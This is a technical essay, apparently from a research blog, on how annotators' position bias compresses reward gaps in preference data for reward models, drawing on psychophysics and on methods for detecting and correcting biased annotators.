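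If the annotators lapse 20% of the time, the learned gaps for the two prompts are 0.78 and 2.05, and the policy chooses the better response 68.5% and 88.6% of the time, matching the annotators' pooled choices, lapses included. Lowering β to 0.78 corrects the policy on the first prompt, but on the second it still gives the much worse response 6.7% of the time instead of 1.8%. Lowering β to 0.51 corrects the policy on the second prompt, but it then chooses the better response to the first 82% of the time, which is too often for a modest preference.

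| | Gap of 1 | Gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards, β = 1 | 73.1% | 98.2% |
| Lapse 20%, β = 1 | 68.5% | 88.6% |
| Lapse 20%, β = 0.78 | 73.1% | 93.3% |
| Lapse 20%, β = 0.51 | 82.0% | 98.2% |
| Shift, q = 80%, β = 1 | 66.0% | 96.4% |
| Shift, q = 80%, β = 0.66 | 73.1% | 99.3% |
| Shift, q = 80%, β = 0.82 | 69.2% | 98.2% |

The last three rows show a shift with a first-choice share of 80%. This biases ties much more than the 20% lapse rate does, but after retuning, the policy is never more than about 4 points off. Retuning to suit the close pair makes the policy slightly too strict about the lopsided pair under a shift, but too lenient under lapses. Leniency is probably worse, because in lopsided pairs one of the responses is really bad.

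### The same mistake in psychophysics

Psychologists encountered pooled order effects long before reward models existed. In a typical perception experiment, an observer compares two stimuli, a standard that stays the same and a test that varies, and says which is longer or heavier. Plotting how often the observer picks the test against its size gives an S-shaped curve, which is steeper for more sensitive observers. Researchers summarize the steepness as the difference limen, which is half the distance between the sizes at which the observer picks the test 25% and 75% of the time.

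Experimenters usually randomize the order and fit one curve to all the answers. Ulrich and Vorberg objected in 2009 that the pooled curve is the average of two curves, one for each order, and that fitting a single curve to it can seriously distort the difference limen (recounted in García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, 2011, *Improving the estimation of psychometric functions in 2AFC discrimination tasks*).

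In the shift model, an unbiased observer needs a gap of ln 3, or 1.10, to choose the better option 75% of the time. With a first-choice share of 60%, the pooled curve reaches 75% at a gap of 1.14. With a share of 80%, it reaches 75% at 1.58, a gap 44% larger than the unbiased observer needs. The observer with the 80% share therefore seems less sensitive, though both perceive the stimuli equally well. In the same way, a reward model fit to the pooled choices learns a gap that is too small.

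To fix this, Ulrich and Vorberg split the answers by display order, fit both curves together and averaged their inverse slopes. They also required the average of the two curves to pass through 50% where the test and the standard are the same size. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana instead let the data determine where the 50% point falls because, they point out, the requirement fails for some stimuli. In an experiment that showed both orders equally often, people judged a vertical line to be longer than a horizontal line of the same length 88% to 96% of the time.

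The equivalent for reward models is to record the display order and, when fitting the labels, add b to the score of whichever response came first. In the shift model this recovers the true gaps, because the log-odds in the two orders average to Δ.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* (García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, 2017) calls data pooled over both orders "uninterpretable" when there are order effects. *Psychophysical Tests Do Not Identify Ocular Dominance Consistently*, a study of 40 observers, found that the curves for the two positions were generally shifted in opposite directions, and concluded that fitting one curve to the pooled data would have given wrong estimates.

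However, *Contrast detection and near threshold discrimination in human vision* (1981) reports that its two observers chose the second interval in 57.5% and 56% of trials, and it treats a bias of this size as negligible for the percentage of correct answers. The shift model supports this judgment, since a 57.5% share for one position shrinks small gaps by only about 2%. These shares cover all trials, though, and the bias in ties alone would be somewhat larger. "Uninterpretable" still seems too strong a word for biases this mild.

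The psychology literature also suggests that a constant shift may be too simple. Ellinghaus, Bausenhart and colleagues (2024), in *Order effects in stimulus discrimination challenge established models of comparative judgement*, combined decades of experiments, most of them on judging durations, and found that the steepness of the curve also depends on the order. People usually discriminate better when the fixed standard comes first. The average difference was 0.61 standard deviations for durations and 0.86 for other quantities. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana argued in 2010 that one such result was an artifact, partly because the researchers fitted curves without a lapse rate. Ellinghaus and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole literature, because methods of analysis varied so much across the studies.

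One possible explanation for order effects is that people give the two stimuli different weights. If annotators did this with chatbot responses, the compression would depend on how good both responses are. Suppose an annotator multiplies the reward of the first response by 1.2 and that of the second by 0.8, with rewards measured from some typical level of quality. For two responses that are both about 5 above that level, this acts like a shift of 0.2 × (5 + 5) = 2, which would more than halve a small gap between them. For two typical responses, the shift would be about zero and the gap would not shrink, so no single value of β could correct both pairs. This weighting may not carry over to chatbot responses, though, because the experiments mostly presented simple stimuli one after the other, while people comparing two texts on a screen can reread the first.

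## Near ties decided by position

Position bias can change a label only if the annotator might have chosen either response. An annotator who finds one response much better will choose it in either position, but a slight bias toward the first response can decide a near tie.

Suppose an annotator could judge the same pair twice and form the same impression of both responses each time, with only the order reversed. In the shift model, this annotator would choose i in both orders with probability σ(Δ − b) and j in both orders with probability 1 − σ(Δ + b). In the remaining cases, a share of σ(Δ + b) − σ(Δ − b), whichever response came first would win, so position decides the label. Under random order, half of those labels match what the annotator would have chosen without the bias, and position changes the other half. With the usual first-choice share of 60% (b ≈ 0.41), the figures are:

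| Reward gap Δ | i wins when first | i wins when second | Labels decided by position | Labels changed by position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 80.3% | 64.4% | 15.9% | 7.9% |
| 3 | 96.8% | 93.1% | 3.7% | 1.9% |

Position changes about five times as many labels at a tie as at a gap of 3. Most of the changes cancel out. At a gap of 1, position moves 3.6% of labels to the better response and 4.3% to the worse one, so the better response's win rate falls by only 0.7 percentage points.

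In the lapse model, a 20% lapse rate means that position decides 20% of labels, however large the gap between the responses. AI judges look more like the shift model. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) had GPT-4 compare three pairs of models and found that its position bias was noticeable when the models performed similarly and almost disappeared when they differed a lot. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes the same pattern. The bias can still be large overall. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), order decided a median of 40% of items across 27 runs with AI judges.

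### What human data show

The evidence on human annotators is less direct. In HelpSteer2, annotators preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%. Close calls account for 3.7 points of this 5.1-point gap, since annotators slightly preferred Response 2 in 18.5% of tasks and Response 1 in 14.8%. Stronger preferences were split more evenly, at 23.1% and 21.7%.

Wang and colleagues scored each annotator's answer from −3 to 3, with positive scores favouring Response 2. For each task, they averaged the three most similar scores and rounded the result, discarding the 10% of tasks in which those three scores were more than two points apart. The average rounded to zero in 22% of tasks, usually because annotators disagreed about a small difference. The percentages above include those tasks, but the researchers dropped them before training, which left 7,118 pairs. This probably removed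 many of the labels that were decided by position, although the slight preferences stayed in.

Averaging over several annotators doesn't remove position bias if they all see the same order. Suppose two responses are equally good and each of three annotators picks the first with 60% probability. The majority then picks the first 65% of the time. Randomizing the order separately for each annotator prevents this. A shared order could also inflate agreement. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of tasks, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that comparisons capture finer differences than ratings do. Some of that consistency could come from a shared bias toward one position.

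Wang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the preference for Response 2 came from stronger models or from the annotators. Response 2 also got the higher helpfulness rating in 39.3% of tasks, against 33.9% for Response 1, but this doesn't settle the question because the same annotators gave those ratings, and any position bias could have affected them too.

Response 2 leads by 25% among slight preferences and 6% among stronger ones. This pattern fits better with annotators who lean toward the later response only when they are nearly undecided than with a uniform shift in every gap, whether from stronger models in slot 2 or a constant position bonus. If every gap had shifted by the same amount, and the gaps followed a bell curve with the dataset's mean (0.065) and standard deviation (1.72), Response 2 would lead by about 4% among slight preferences and by 9% to 14% among stronger ones. The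 evidence is weak because averages of three rounded scores needn't follow a bell curve.

Annotators leaned less overall in a newer dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which has 40,476 samples with the same answer options. The paper reports the average score instead of a percentage split. The average is −0.003 overall, but −0.128 for coding tasks, where annotators leaned toward Response 1, and between 0.023 and 0.042 for the other three groups of tasks, where they leaned toward Response 2. With 8,857 coding samples, −0.128 is about six standard errors from zero, so it is very unlikely to be chance. Wang, Zeng and colleagues call the bias low because the scores have a standard deviation of nearly 2, and they offer the same two explanations as for HelpSteer2.

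In programming, the bias can be much larger. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a code editor extension that shows programmers two completions, one above the other, in random order. Users accepted the top one 86% of the time. Because the order was random, this can't be explained by stronger models appearing on top more often. Accepting the top completion takes one key (Tab) and accepting the bottom one takes two (Shift and Tab), but users took a median of 6 seconds to choose the top one, so they weren't just pressing Tab by reflex. They took 9 seconds to choose the bottom one, and longer still when the two completions were similar. The time they took to choose the top one showed no such trend. Perhaps the users who compared the completions closely mostly chose the bottom one.

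If lapses alone explained the 86%, users would have taken the top completion without comparing in 72% of votes, and even a perfect model could win at most 64% of its comparisons. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) reuses these votes but keeps only those in which the user chose the second completion, in case users had accepted the first without looking at the other. This discards most of the data. Under the lapse model, the filter removes the bias completely, because every remaining vote is a real comparison and the odds of winning are again e^Δ. Under the shift model, it exaggerates the gaps, because a user who overcomes a strong lean toward the first completion must have found the second much better. Near a tie, it multiplies the gap by twice the first-choice share, or about 1.7 when that share is 86%.

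### A zone of indifference

A different model applies to annotators who favour one position only when they can't decide. *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* gives a full account of one that García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana developed for perception experiments. The observer forms a noisy impression of how much the second stimulus exceeds the first. If the perceived difference is above an upper boundary, the observer judges the second to be greater, and if it is below a lower boundary, the first. Between the boundaries, the observer is undecided. If the experiment allows only two answers, an undecided observer has to guess, and the guess may favour one position.

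Applied to preference labels, let w be the chance that the annotator finds i clearly better, u the chance of being undecided, and g the chance that a guess goes to the first response. Response i then wins with probability

w + gu when it appears first, and w + (1 − g)u when it appears second.

The average is w + u/2, which doesn't depend on g, so an annotator who always guesses the first response produces the same pooled preference probability as one who flips a fair coin. When the display order is random, biased guessing does no harm beyond that of the indecision.

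To compare this with the shift model, suppose the noise in the annotator's impression is logistic, as in Bradley-Terry, and the annotator is undecided whenever the impression is within 1.39 of zero. At a true gap of 1, the annotator finds i clearly better 40.5% of the time and j clearly better 8.4% of the time, and is undecided the remaining 51.1%.

| Annotator, at a gap of 1 | i first | i second | Pooled |
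|---|---|---|---|
| Indecisive, always guesses the first | 91.6% | 40.5% | 66.0% |
| Indecisive, guesses the first 3 times in 4 | 78.8% | 53.2% | 66.0% |
| Indecisive, flips a coin | 66.0% | 66.0% | 66.0% |
| Shift of 1.39 | 91.6% | 40.5% | 66.0% |
| Shift removed | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

The annotator who always guesses the first response has exactly the same win rates as the one with a shift of 1.39, because both choose the first response unless the second seems better by more than 1.39. A developer can't distinguish these two annotators from forced-choice labels, even with the display order recorded. The indecision paper makes a similar point about experiments with two answers, where a model without indecision fits the data almost as well as one with it.

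The annotator with the shift has a weak but real preference, which the position bias overrides. Without the bias, i would win 73.1% of the time, and the reward model would learn the true gap of 1 instead of 0.66. The indecisive annotator would decide near ties by coin flip instead of by position, so i would still win 66.0% of the time and the learned gap would stay at 0.66. Warning annotators about position bias would therefore improve the first annotator's labels but not those of the second, who may need more time or clearer criteria.

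This result requires the zone of indifference to be centred on zero. If it isn't, the annotator needs a larger difference to choose one position than the other, which brings back a shift. The annotator's behaviour must also not depend on which of the two responses comes first. *Correction to "Reminder and 2AFC tasks provide similar estimates of the difference limen"* (García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, 2012) shows that if observers lapse more in one order than in the other, the pooled curve no longer crosses 50% where the two stimuli seem equal. Suppose two responses are equally good, and annotators choose the first 60% of the time, except that they click at random in 40% of the comparisons in which the longer response comes second. They then choose the longer response 60% of the time when it is first and 44% when it is second, or 52% overall. In perception experiments, the distortion is negligible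 at typical lapse rates.

### Telling indecision from a shift

Adding a third answer, "undecided", distinguishes the two models. Indecisive annotators would choose it instead of guessing, and display order would stop affecting their remaining choices. Annotators with a shift would still lean toward one position.

*Improving the estimation of psychometric functions in 2AFC discrimination tasks* tested this on the two researchers themselves, who judged whether a vertical or a horizontal line was longer. They first had to choose one of the lines, then repeated the experiment with a key for "undecided". They counted each undecided answer as half a vote for each line, as the psychophysicist Gustav Fechner had proposed in 1860. The curves for the two orders moved closer together but still clearly differed, so guessing seems to have caused only part of the order effect.

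The indecision paper also compared the formats in simulation, with 2,000 sets of true values and 40 trials per order at each of 11 stimulus levels. Three-answer data gave more accurate estimates than forced choices, which recovered the boundaries of the zone of indifference very poorly.

In *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making*, Linares, Aguilar-Lleyda and López-Moliner (2019) found evidence for the shift model. Their participants saw a striped pattern for a tenth of a second and pressed a key to say which way it tilted. In some trials the researchers reversed which key went with which tilt. A participant who saw the pattern as tilted would switch keys, while one who favoured a key would keep pressing it. Of 32 participants, 30 had a bias in what they saw and 15 had a bias toward a key.

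The researchers fitted both models to the 19 sets of trials with a significant key bias. The shift model did better in 18, after a penalty for the indecision model's two extra parameters. A simpler indecision model with a centred zone did worse in all 19. Adding lapses that always went to one key didn't significantly improve the fit for anyone, which counts against a pure lapse model too. These participants judged one pattern at a time, though, and people comparing two long answers have many more reasons to be undecided.

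Developers could adapt the reversal by sometimes asking annotators which response is worse. An annotator who tends to click the left button would click it under both questions, favoring the left response when asked which is better and the right response when asked which is worse. An annotator who thinks better of whichever response came first would choose the other one as worse. This test distinguishes a bias in clicking from a bias in judgment, but developers would need to offer a third answer to learn how often annotators are undecided.

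### Forced choice or a tie option

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for leaving out a tie option, as Wang and colleagues did. Fifteen experts made 45,900 comparisons between Chinese paintings and could answer A, B or tie. Their tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and experts who used ties more agreed less with the consensus. The researchers suggest that too many ties hide real differences in quality. Another possible explanation is that less certain experts declared more ties and judged less reliably. Each expert picked A between 52.8% and 70.0% of the time, which could reflect a position bias or better paintings on side A.

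Other recent projects do allow ties. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of advertising in chatbot answers, randomizes the left-right order and includes a tie option on each question.

A tie option helps only if the developer handles the ties well. Counting each tie as half a win gives the same average as a forced guess under random order, without the noise from guessing. For the indecisive annotator in the table, counting ties this way shrinks a true gap of 1 to a learned gap of 0.66. Dropping the ties inflates the gap to 1.57, because an annotator with such a wide zone of indifference decides only when the difference seems large.

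Dropping ties still gives the true gap in another standard model, which Davidson proposed in 1970. In that model, the probabilities of a win, a loss and a tie are in the proportions e^(Δ/2) : e^(−Δ/2) : ν, where ν sets how common ties are. Wins and losses therefore keep the ratio e^Δ whatever the value of ν. The two models also predict different tie rates. With a zone of 1.39, the indecisive annotator declares a tie 60% of the time when the responses are equally good and 15% of the time at a gap of 3. With ν set to match the 60%, Davidson's model predicts 39% at a gap of 3. A developer with enough labels on lopsided pairs could check which prediction is closer before deciding what to do with ties.

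### When both responses are strong

All the models so far assume that only the gap in quality between two responses matters, so two excellent responses produce the same bias as two poor ones with the same gap. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, drops this assumption for chess, where playing white is the equivalent of appearing first. In this model, both white's advantage and the chance of a draw can vary with the players' average strength.

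Fitted to 24,888 games from the US Chess Open between 2006 and 2019, this model did better than one with constant effects. Among games that had a winner, white won 54.5% between two players rated 1,500 and 55.4% between two players rated about 1,850. The evidence for that increase is thin, since the 95% interval for its parameter runs from 0.000 to 0.074. The evidence that stronger players draw more often is much clearer. Glickman's estimates imply a draw rate of about 24% between the weaker players and 28% between the stronger ones, when neither has an advantage from colour.

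If annotators behaved the same way, random order would still preserve the ranking within each pair, because the average quality of the two responses is the same in both orders. Reward gaps would shrink more between strong responses than between weak ones, but the chess figures suggest that this effect would be slight. In those figures, the equivalent shift b grows by about 0.02 for each unit of average strength, compared with 0.4 in the earlier example of an annotator who overweights the first response by a fifth and underweights the second by the same amount.

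The growth in ties could matter more. If annotators are undecided more often between two strong responses than between two weak ones, forced choices will contain more guesses as chatbots improve, and position will decide more of the labels. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a comparison of speech generators for Indian languages, replaces the tie option with "Both Good" and "Both Bad". Those answers would show whether indecision is more common among strong responses.

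## Annotators with different biases

Suppose half the annotators have a shift b of +ln 4, so they choose the first response in 80% of ties, and the other half have a shift of −ln 4, so they choose it in 20%. Across the whole dataset, annotators choose the first response half the time, so a developer who checks only that total would conclude that position has no effect. But under random order, a lean towards the first response shrinks reward gaps as much as an equal lean towards the second. Because both groups shrink small gaps equally, the reward model learns them at 0.64 of their true size.

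For small shifts, the shrinkage factor is about 1 − E[b²]/4, where E[b²] is the annotators' average squared shift. That average equals the square of the mean shift plus the variance, so variation between annotators shrinks small gaps about as much as a shared shift of the same size. Small gaps shrink by about 4% if every annotator has a shift of 0.41, or if the shifts average zero with a standard deviation of 0.41.

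The simplest correction is to estimate one b for the whole project and add it to the score of whichever response came first, but this can fail when annotators have different biases. With half the annotators at +ln 4 and half at −ln 4, the estimate is zero and the correction does nothing. An even split between left and right clicks can also conceal lapses. If 10% of annotators always click left and 10% always click right, the split is even, but a fifth of the labels carry no information about the responses and no learned gap can exceed 2.20.

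A developer who has kept annotator IDs and display orders can check whether annotators have different position biases. Under random order, an unbiased annotator chooses the first response half the time on average, even if one response in each pair is much better. If no annotator is biased, individual rates should vary around 50% only by chance, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points when each annotator has made 25 comparisons. If half the annotators instead choose the first response 60% of the time and half 40%, the standard deviation rises to 14 points. Twenty-five comparisons each are too few to tell which annotators are biased, but with a few thousand annotators the extra variation would be unmistakable.

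Published datasets usually include only the total across annotators. Wang, Zeng and colleagues called the position bias in HelpSteer3 low based on such averages, but more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions worked on the dataset, and their individual biases could have cancelled within each type of task. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), humans chose the second response almost exactly half the time under random order, while one AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose it over 60% of the time. The human figure rules out a substantial average bias, but the ±ln 4 annotators would produce the same figure.

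### Individual leans

Biologists have met the same problem in honeybees. *Obstacle traversal and route choice in flying honeybees* reports that 102 bees, as a group, showed no preference between two equally wide openings. It notes that the bees may all have been unbiased, or left-biased and right-biased bees may have balanced out. When measured individually, the bees differed in both the direction and the strength of their bias.

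In the experiment with tilted patterns by Linares and colleagues, some participants leaned towards "clockwise" and others towards "counterclockwise". Treviño, Castiello and colleagues (2021), in *Isomorphic decisional biases across perceptual tasks*, let volunteers push a joystick left or right for the same reward. The balance between left and right varied widely from person to person, but each person's balance stayed similar across two days and was distinctive enough to help identify them. This stability gives some support to estimating one b per annotator, although pushing a joystick is very different from comparing two essays.

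The position bias of AI judges may be less stable. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, judges chose the first text between 11% and 92% of the time across 27 runs. In one comparison, a GPT-3.5 judge chose the first text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in another on the same day.

### Detecting biased annotators

Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators*, built a method for finding people with a position bias in crowdsourced comparisons. Their model is linear. If an annotator sees item i on the left and item j on the right, the answer is

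Y = θ_i − θ_j + γ + noise,

where Y is +1 for choosing the left item and −1 for the right, θ is an item's score, and γ is the annotator's own position term. A positive γ means a lean to the left. They assume that γ is zero for most people.

The method fits the scores and position terms together, under a penalty that holds every position term at zero, and then gradually relaxes the penalty. The terms of the most one-sided annotators become nonzero first. To decide where to stop, the method gives each annotator a "knockoff", an artificial position term with the same correlations as the real one but no effect on the labels. A knockoff that becomes nonzero before its real counterpart is a false alarm, so the number of these knockoffs gives an estimate of how many flagged annotators are unbiased. The method sets the cutoff to keep the estimated share of flagged annotators who are unbiased at about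 10%, then refits the scores with position terms for the flagged annotators only.

In a simulation with 100 careful annotators and 50 biased ones, the method found at least 48 of the 50 on average. Real data gave these results:

| Task | Comparisons | Annotators | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which face is older? | 14,011 | 94 | 17 |
| Which text is harder to read? | 8,000 | 346 | 6 |
| Which college is more attractive? | 8,823 | 340 | 36 |

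In the college data, the overall click rate hides extreme individual biases. Of the 36 flagged annotators, 12 clicked only left and 6 clicked only right, but together the 36 clicked left in just 60% of their 2,008 comparisons.

Xu and colleagues take the 6 flags on the reading task as a sign that the annotators there were good. That may be right, but those annotators made only about 23 comparisons each, compared with about 149 on the face task. Someone who clicks left 60% of the time would average about 14 left clicks out of 23, less than one standard deviation from an even split, so the method would have been very unlikely to flag them.

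In a fourth task, on image quality, the biases had a shared cause. For one reference image, the method flagged 20 observers. All of them leaned left, and 13 never clicked right. The researchers later found that the platform had preselected the left button, so lazy workers could submit without choosing. Biases that come from the interface push everyone the same way, so they do show up in the total.

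Correcting for the flagged annotators changed the order of similarly rated faces. The researchers highlight 14 of the 30 images, in five groups with similar scores, and report that the corrected order agreed better with the people's true ages. In this model γ cancels on average under random placement. The biased annotators therefore probably distorted the ranking by chance, through extra noise and slightly uneven placement, which swap the items with the closest scores first.

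The linear model handles annotators who always click the same side badly, though. If someone always clicks left, Y is always +1, and γ = 1 fits every click. The residual is then zero for every pair, which counts in the model as evidence that all the items are tied. The correction accounts for the position bias but still pulls the items' scores closer together.

### Why a cutoff on left clicks doesn't work

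*SIPO* discarded responses from annotators who chose the same side in almost every comparison regardless of content. This filter catches people who aren't reading, but it would miss someone who chooses the left response in 70% of ties.

Lowering the cutoff creates a different problem, because a careful annotator can click left six times in a row if the left item is better each time. If 346 careful annotators each judged six random pairs, about 11 would click the same side every time. On the reading task, two annotators clicked left in all six of their comparisons. Xu and colleagues' method flagged the one who agreed with the overall ranking in three comparisons and cleared the one who agreed in five.

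In the college data, the method flagged someone with 253 left clicks and 324 right clicks. Only 56% of the clicks were on the right, but a split that uneven is very unlikely to be chance over 577 comparisons. A percentage cutoff low enough to catch this person would also throw out a large share of the careful annotators who made few comparisons.

I wouldn't trust every individual verdict from the decoy method either: it flagged one college annotator who had made a single comparison.

 

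### FactorBT: an honest share and a lean for each worker

The worker model of Bugakova and colleagues, called factorBT, suits lapses better. If h is the share of answers a worker gives honestly and g, the worker's lean, is the chance that any other answer goes to the first item, item i wins with probability

hσ(Δ) + (1 − h)g when first, and hσ(Δ) + (1 − h)(1 − g) when second.

This is the lapse model with a separate lapse rate, 1 − h, for each worker. A worker who always clicks left gets an h near zero and has almost no influence on the scores. The full model can also include other irrelevant features, such as a page's background design.

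In a simulation with 100 workers and 40 labels each, the estimated item scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the true ones. The correlation was 0.81 for the parameter behind h and only about 0.5 for the workers' reactions to two irrelevant features. Item scores can therefore be accurate without precise estimates of each worker's biases.

The researchers then used a reading-difficulty dataset with 490 passages and 624 workers, and added simulated workers who always chose the first passage. Even when they added as many simulated workers as real ones, factorBT's accuracy held steady while the other methods' accuracy fell. factorBT was also the most accurate method without simulated workers, which the researchers take as evidence of position bias in the original data.

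They also showed workers the first page of Google results next to the fifth page from Yandex, so Google should have won. As the researchers added left-clickers, only factorBT and the plain Bradley-Terry model ranked Google higher throughout. The plain model's success fits the earlier argument that noise from random order shrinks a margin without reversing it.

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, ran factorBT again alongside several rivals. Accuracy here is the share of item pairs that a method puts in the right order:

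| Model | What it estimates for each annotator | Faces | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Nothing | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| FactorBT | Honest share and lean | 79.16% | 69.47% |
| CrowdBT | Chance of giving the honest answer instead of its reverse | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| BoRaEM (their own) | Sensitivity to the reward gap | 79.21% | 69.59% |

FactorBT gained 1.4 points on the reading task and 0.15 on the face task. But CrowdBT and BoRaEM did slightly better on both without using position, so most of the gain probably comes from giving less weight to careless workers, whatever kind of errors they made.

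Another likely reason for the small gains on faces is that the dataset already excluded workers who failed test pairs with large age differences. Such easy pairs expose lapses but hardly reveal shifts, so there were probably few lapsing workers left for factorBT to discount.

BoRaEM assumes that annotator s chooses i with probability σ(β_s Δ), where β_s is 1 for an ideal annotator and 0 for a random clicker. Under random order, an annotator with a shift of ln 4 in either direction looks like someone with a β_s of 0.64 on near ties, so the model discounts position bias without data on the order. But it can only do this relative to other annotators, because doubling every reward and halving every β_s leaves the predictions unchanged. If all annotators are equally biased, the fit can't show that the bias has compressed the rewards. A position term avoids this problem because it uses the difference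 in choices between the two display orders.

Estimating annotator terms also takes data. In Shejole and colleagues' simulations without malicious workers, the plain Bradley-Terry model did better than the models with these terms when comparisons were scarce.

### Annotator terms in reward modelling

The same idea applies to a reward model. The developer gives each annotator their own shift b_s instead of one shared b, adds it to the score of whichever response that person saw first, and learns the shifts along with the reward. The developer leaves the shifts out at prediction time.

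How well this works depends on how many labels each annotator contributed. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of its data. With so many labels per person, b_s is easy to estimate. In HelpSteer3, three to five annotators labelled each of 40,476 samples, but the average annotator contributed only about 20 to 30 labels. The standard error of a shift estimated from 25 near ties is about 0.4, as large as the shift of 0.41 that produces a 60% first-choice share. For such annotators, the developer would have to pull the estimates towards a group average.

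Recent work has mostly used reliability scores instead. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates each annotator's probability of answering A, B or "tie" for each possible true answer. If A and B record display positions, these probabilities can capture a bias toward one position, and the method uses them to infer the true preference. It then reduces them to one score, the annotator's average chance of being right, and uses that score to weight each pair in direct preference optimization. Leaving ties aside, an annotator who is right 95% of the time when A is better and 65% when B is better gets the same score as one who is right 80% of the time in both cases.

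Ghafouri and colleagues propose weighting annotators by several kinds of consistency, including whether their choices stay the same when the response order changes. Comparing annotators on this measure would require giving them pairs of equal difficulty, because position decides far fewer labels when one response is clearly better than when the two are nearly tied. Otherwise, annotators with easier pairs would look more reliable than they are.

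Luo and colleagues weight each comparison instead of each annotator, so their method doesn't need annotator IDs. It relies on most comparisons being reliable and discounts the few that don't fit. When position decides a near tie, either outcome fits well enough, so the method seems unlikely to detect these comparisons.

### One coin per pair or one per annotator

Many projects collect several labels for each pair of responses and keep the majority's choice. "Random order" can then mean that all annotators see the pair in the same randomly chosen order, or that each annotator's order is randomized separately.

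A majority vote strengthens the bias when all annotators see the responses in the same order. If three annotators each pick the first response of a tied pair with probability 0.7, the majority picks it with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 78%. If the order is randomized separately for each annotator, each vote is equally likely to go to either response, and so is the majority.

The shared coin still treats the two responses equally across many pairs, so it doesn't favour a kind of response. The harm is that extra votes stop helping. This table shows how often the majority chooses the better response when the gap is 0.5 and the first-choice share is 70%:

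| Annotators per pair | Shared order | Separate orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 63% | 65% |
| 5 | 64% | 69% |
| 101 | 52% | 98% |

Panels of 101 annotators per pair are unrealistic, but the last row shows the effect of each design as panels grow. The shift here is 0.85, larger than the gap, so most annotators prefer whichever response they see first. If they all see the same order, a large enough panel will almost always choose that response by majority vote, and the label will show only which response the coin flip put first.

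Checks based on agreement make this worse. In the tied example, three biased annotators who see the responses in the same order vote unanimously 37% of the time, compared with 25% for unbiased annotators. Of the biased annotators' unanimous votes, 93% go to the first response. A method that gives unanimous pairs more weight, such as Huang and colleagues', would therefore emphasize labels caused by position bias.

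When Wang and colleagues filtered the HelpSteer2 answers for agreement, their agreement score, a weighted kappa, rose from 0.489 to 0.843. They report position preferences by task, which suggests that all annotators on a task saw the responses in the same order. If so, and if each of five annotators chose the first response in a tied pair 70% of the time, the three most similar answers would favour the first response about 84% of the time.

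Papers often leave the design unclear. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) had three people compare 150 pairs and took the majority vote, with the order "randomized for each example", which could describe either design.

Randomizing the order too rarely causes a different problem. Suppose an interface flips one coin per annotator and keeps model A in the same position for the whole session. With 20 annotators who each label the same number of comparisons, the share of comparisons in which A comes first has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. If A comes first 61% of the time and annotators choose the first response 60% of the time, A wins 52% of its comparisons against an equally good model. Collecting more labels from the same annotators in the same order won't fix this.

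Separate flips of response order can't remove influences unrelated to order. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that stress or fatigue could shift many annotators' preferences in the same direction, and that agreement checks would miss it. They propose a test for this.

### When biased annotators share the same prompts

Developers rarely assign annotators to prompts at random. For HelpSteer3, the coding annotators needed software engineering experience, the science and mathematics annotators needed a relevant degree, and a separate vendor supplied the multilingual annotators. If one of these groups has stronger position biases, the reward gaps shrink more on its prompts than on other prompts.

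Suppose the annotators for general prompts are unbiased and those for coding prompts have shifts of ±ln 4. A true gap of 1 is learned as 1 on general prompts and 0.66 on coding prompts. A policy trained with β = 1, starting from even odds, would choose the better response 73% of the time on general prompts and 66% on coding prompts. The developer would see less improvement at coding and might blame the prompts. Lowering β to 0.66 would raise the coding figure to 73%, but it would also raise the general figure to 82%.

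Uneven shrinkage can also reverse a ranking. Suppose helpful code comments are worth 1 and a friendly tone is worth 0.8. The reward model learns about comments only from coding prompts and about tone only from general ones, and it assigns them values of 0.66 and 0.8. It then scores a response with a friendly tone above one with good comments, although annotators without position bias would prefer the one with good comments. Each group ranked its own pairs correctly, and the error appears only when the model combines what it learned from both.

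It's hard to say how large this effect is in real data. In HelpSteer3, Wang, Zeng and colleagues found that strong preferences were common in the three groups from one vendor, while the multilingual annotators clustered near "equally good". They suggest that the vendors may have trained people differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. Either cause could make reward gaps differ between groups without any position bias. In Copilot Arena, programmers chose the top completion 86% of the time. If that rate held at ties, it would multiply small reward gaps by about 0.48, but people accepting code suggestions while they work may behave very differently from paid annotators.

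If annotators have the expertise to label several prompt types, mixing them across those types distributes the shrinkage evenly, and a single β can then correct most of it. If they don't, the developer can estimate the spread of shifts separately for each group from the scatter of individual first-choice rates.

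## The cost in effective sample size

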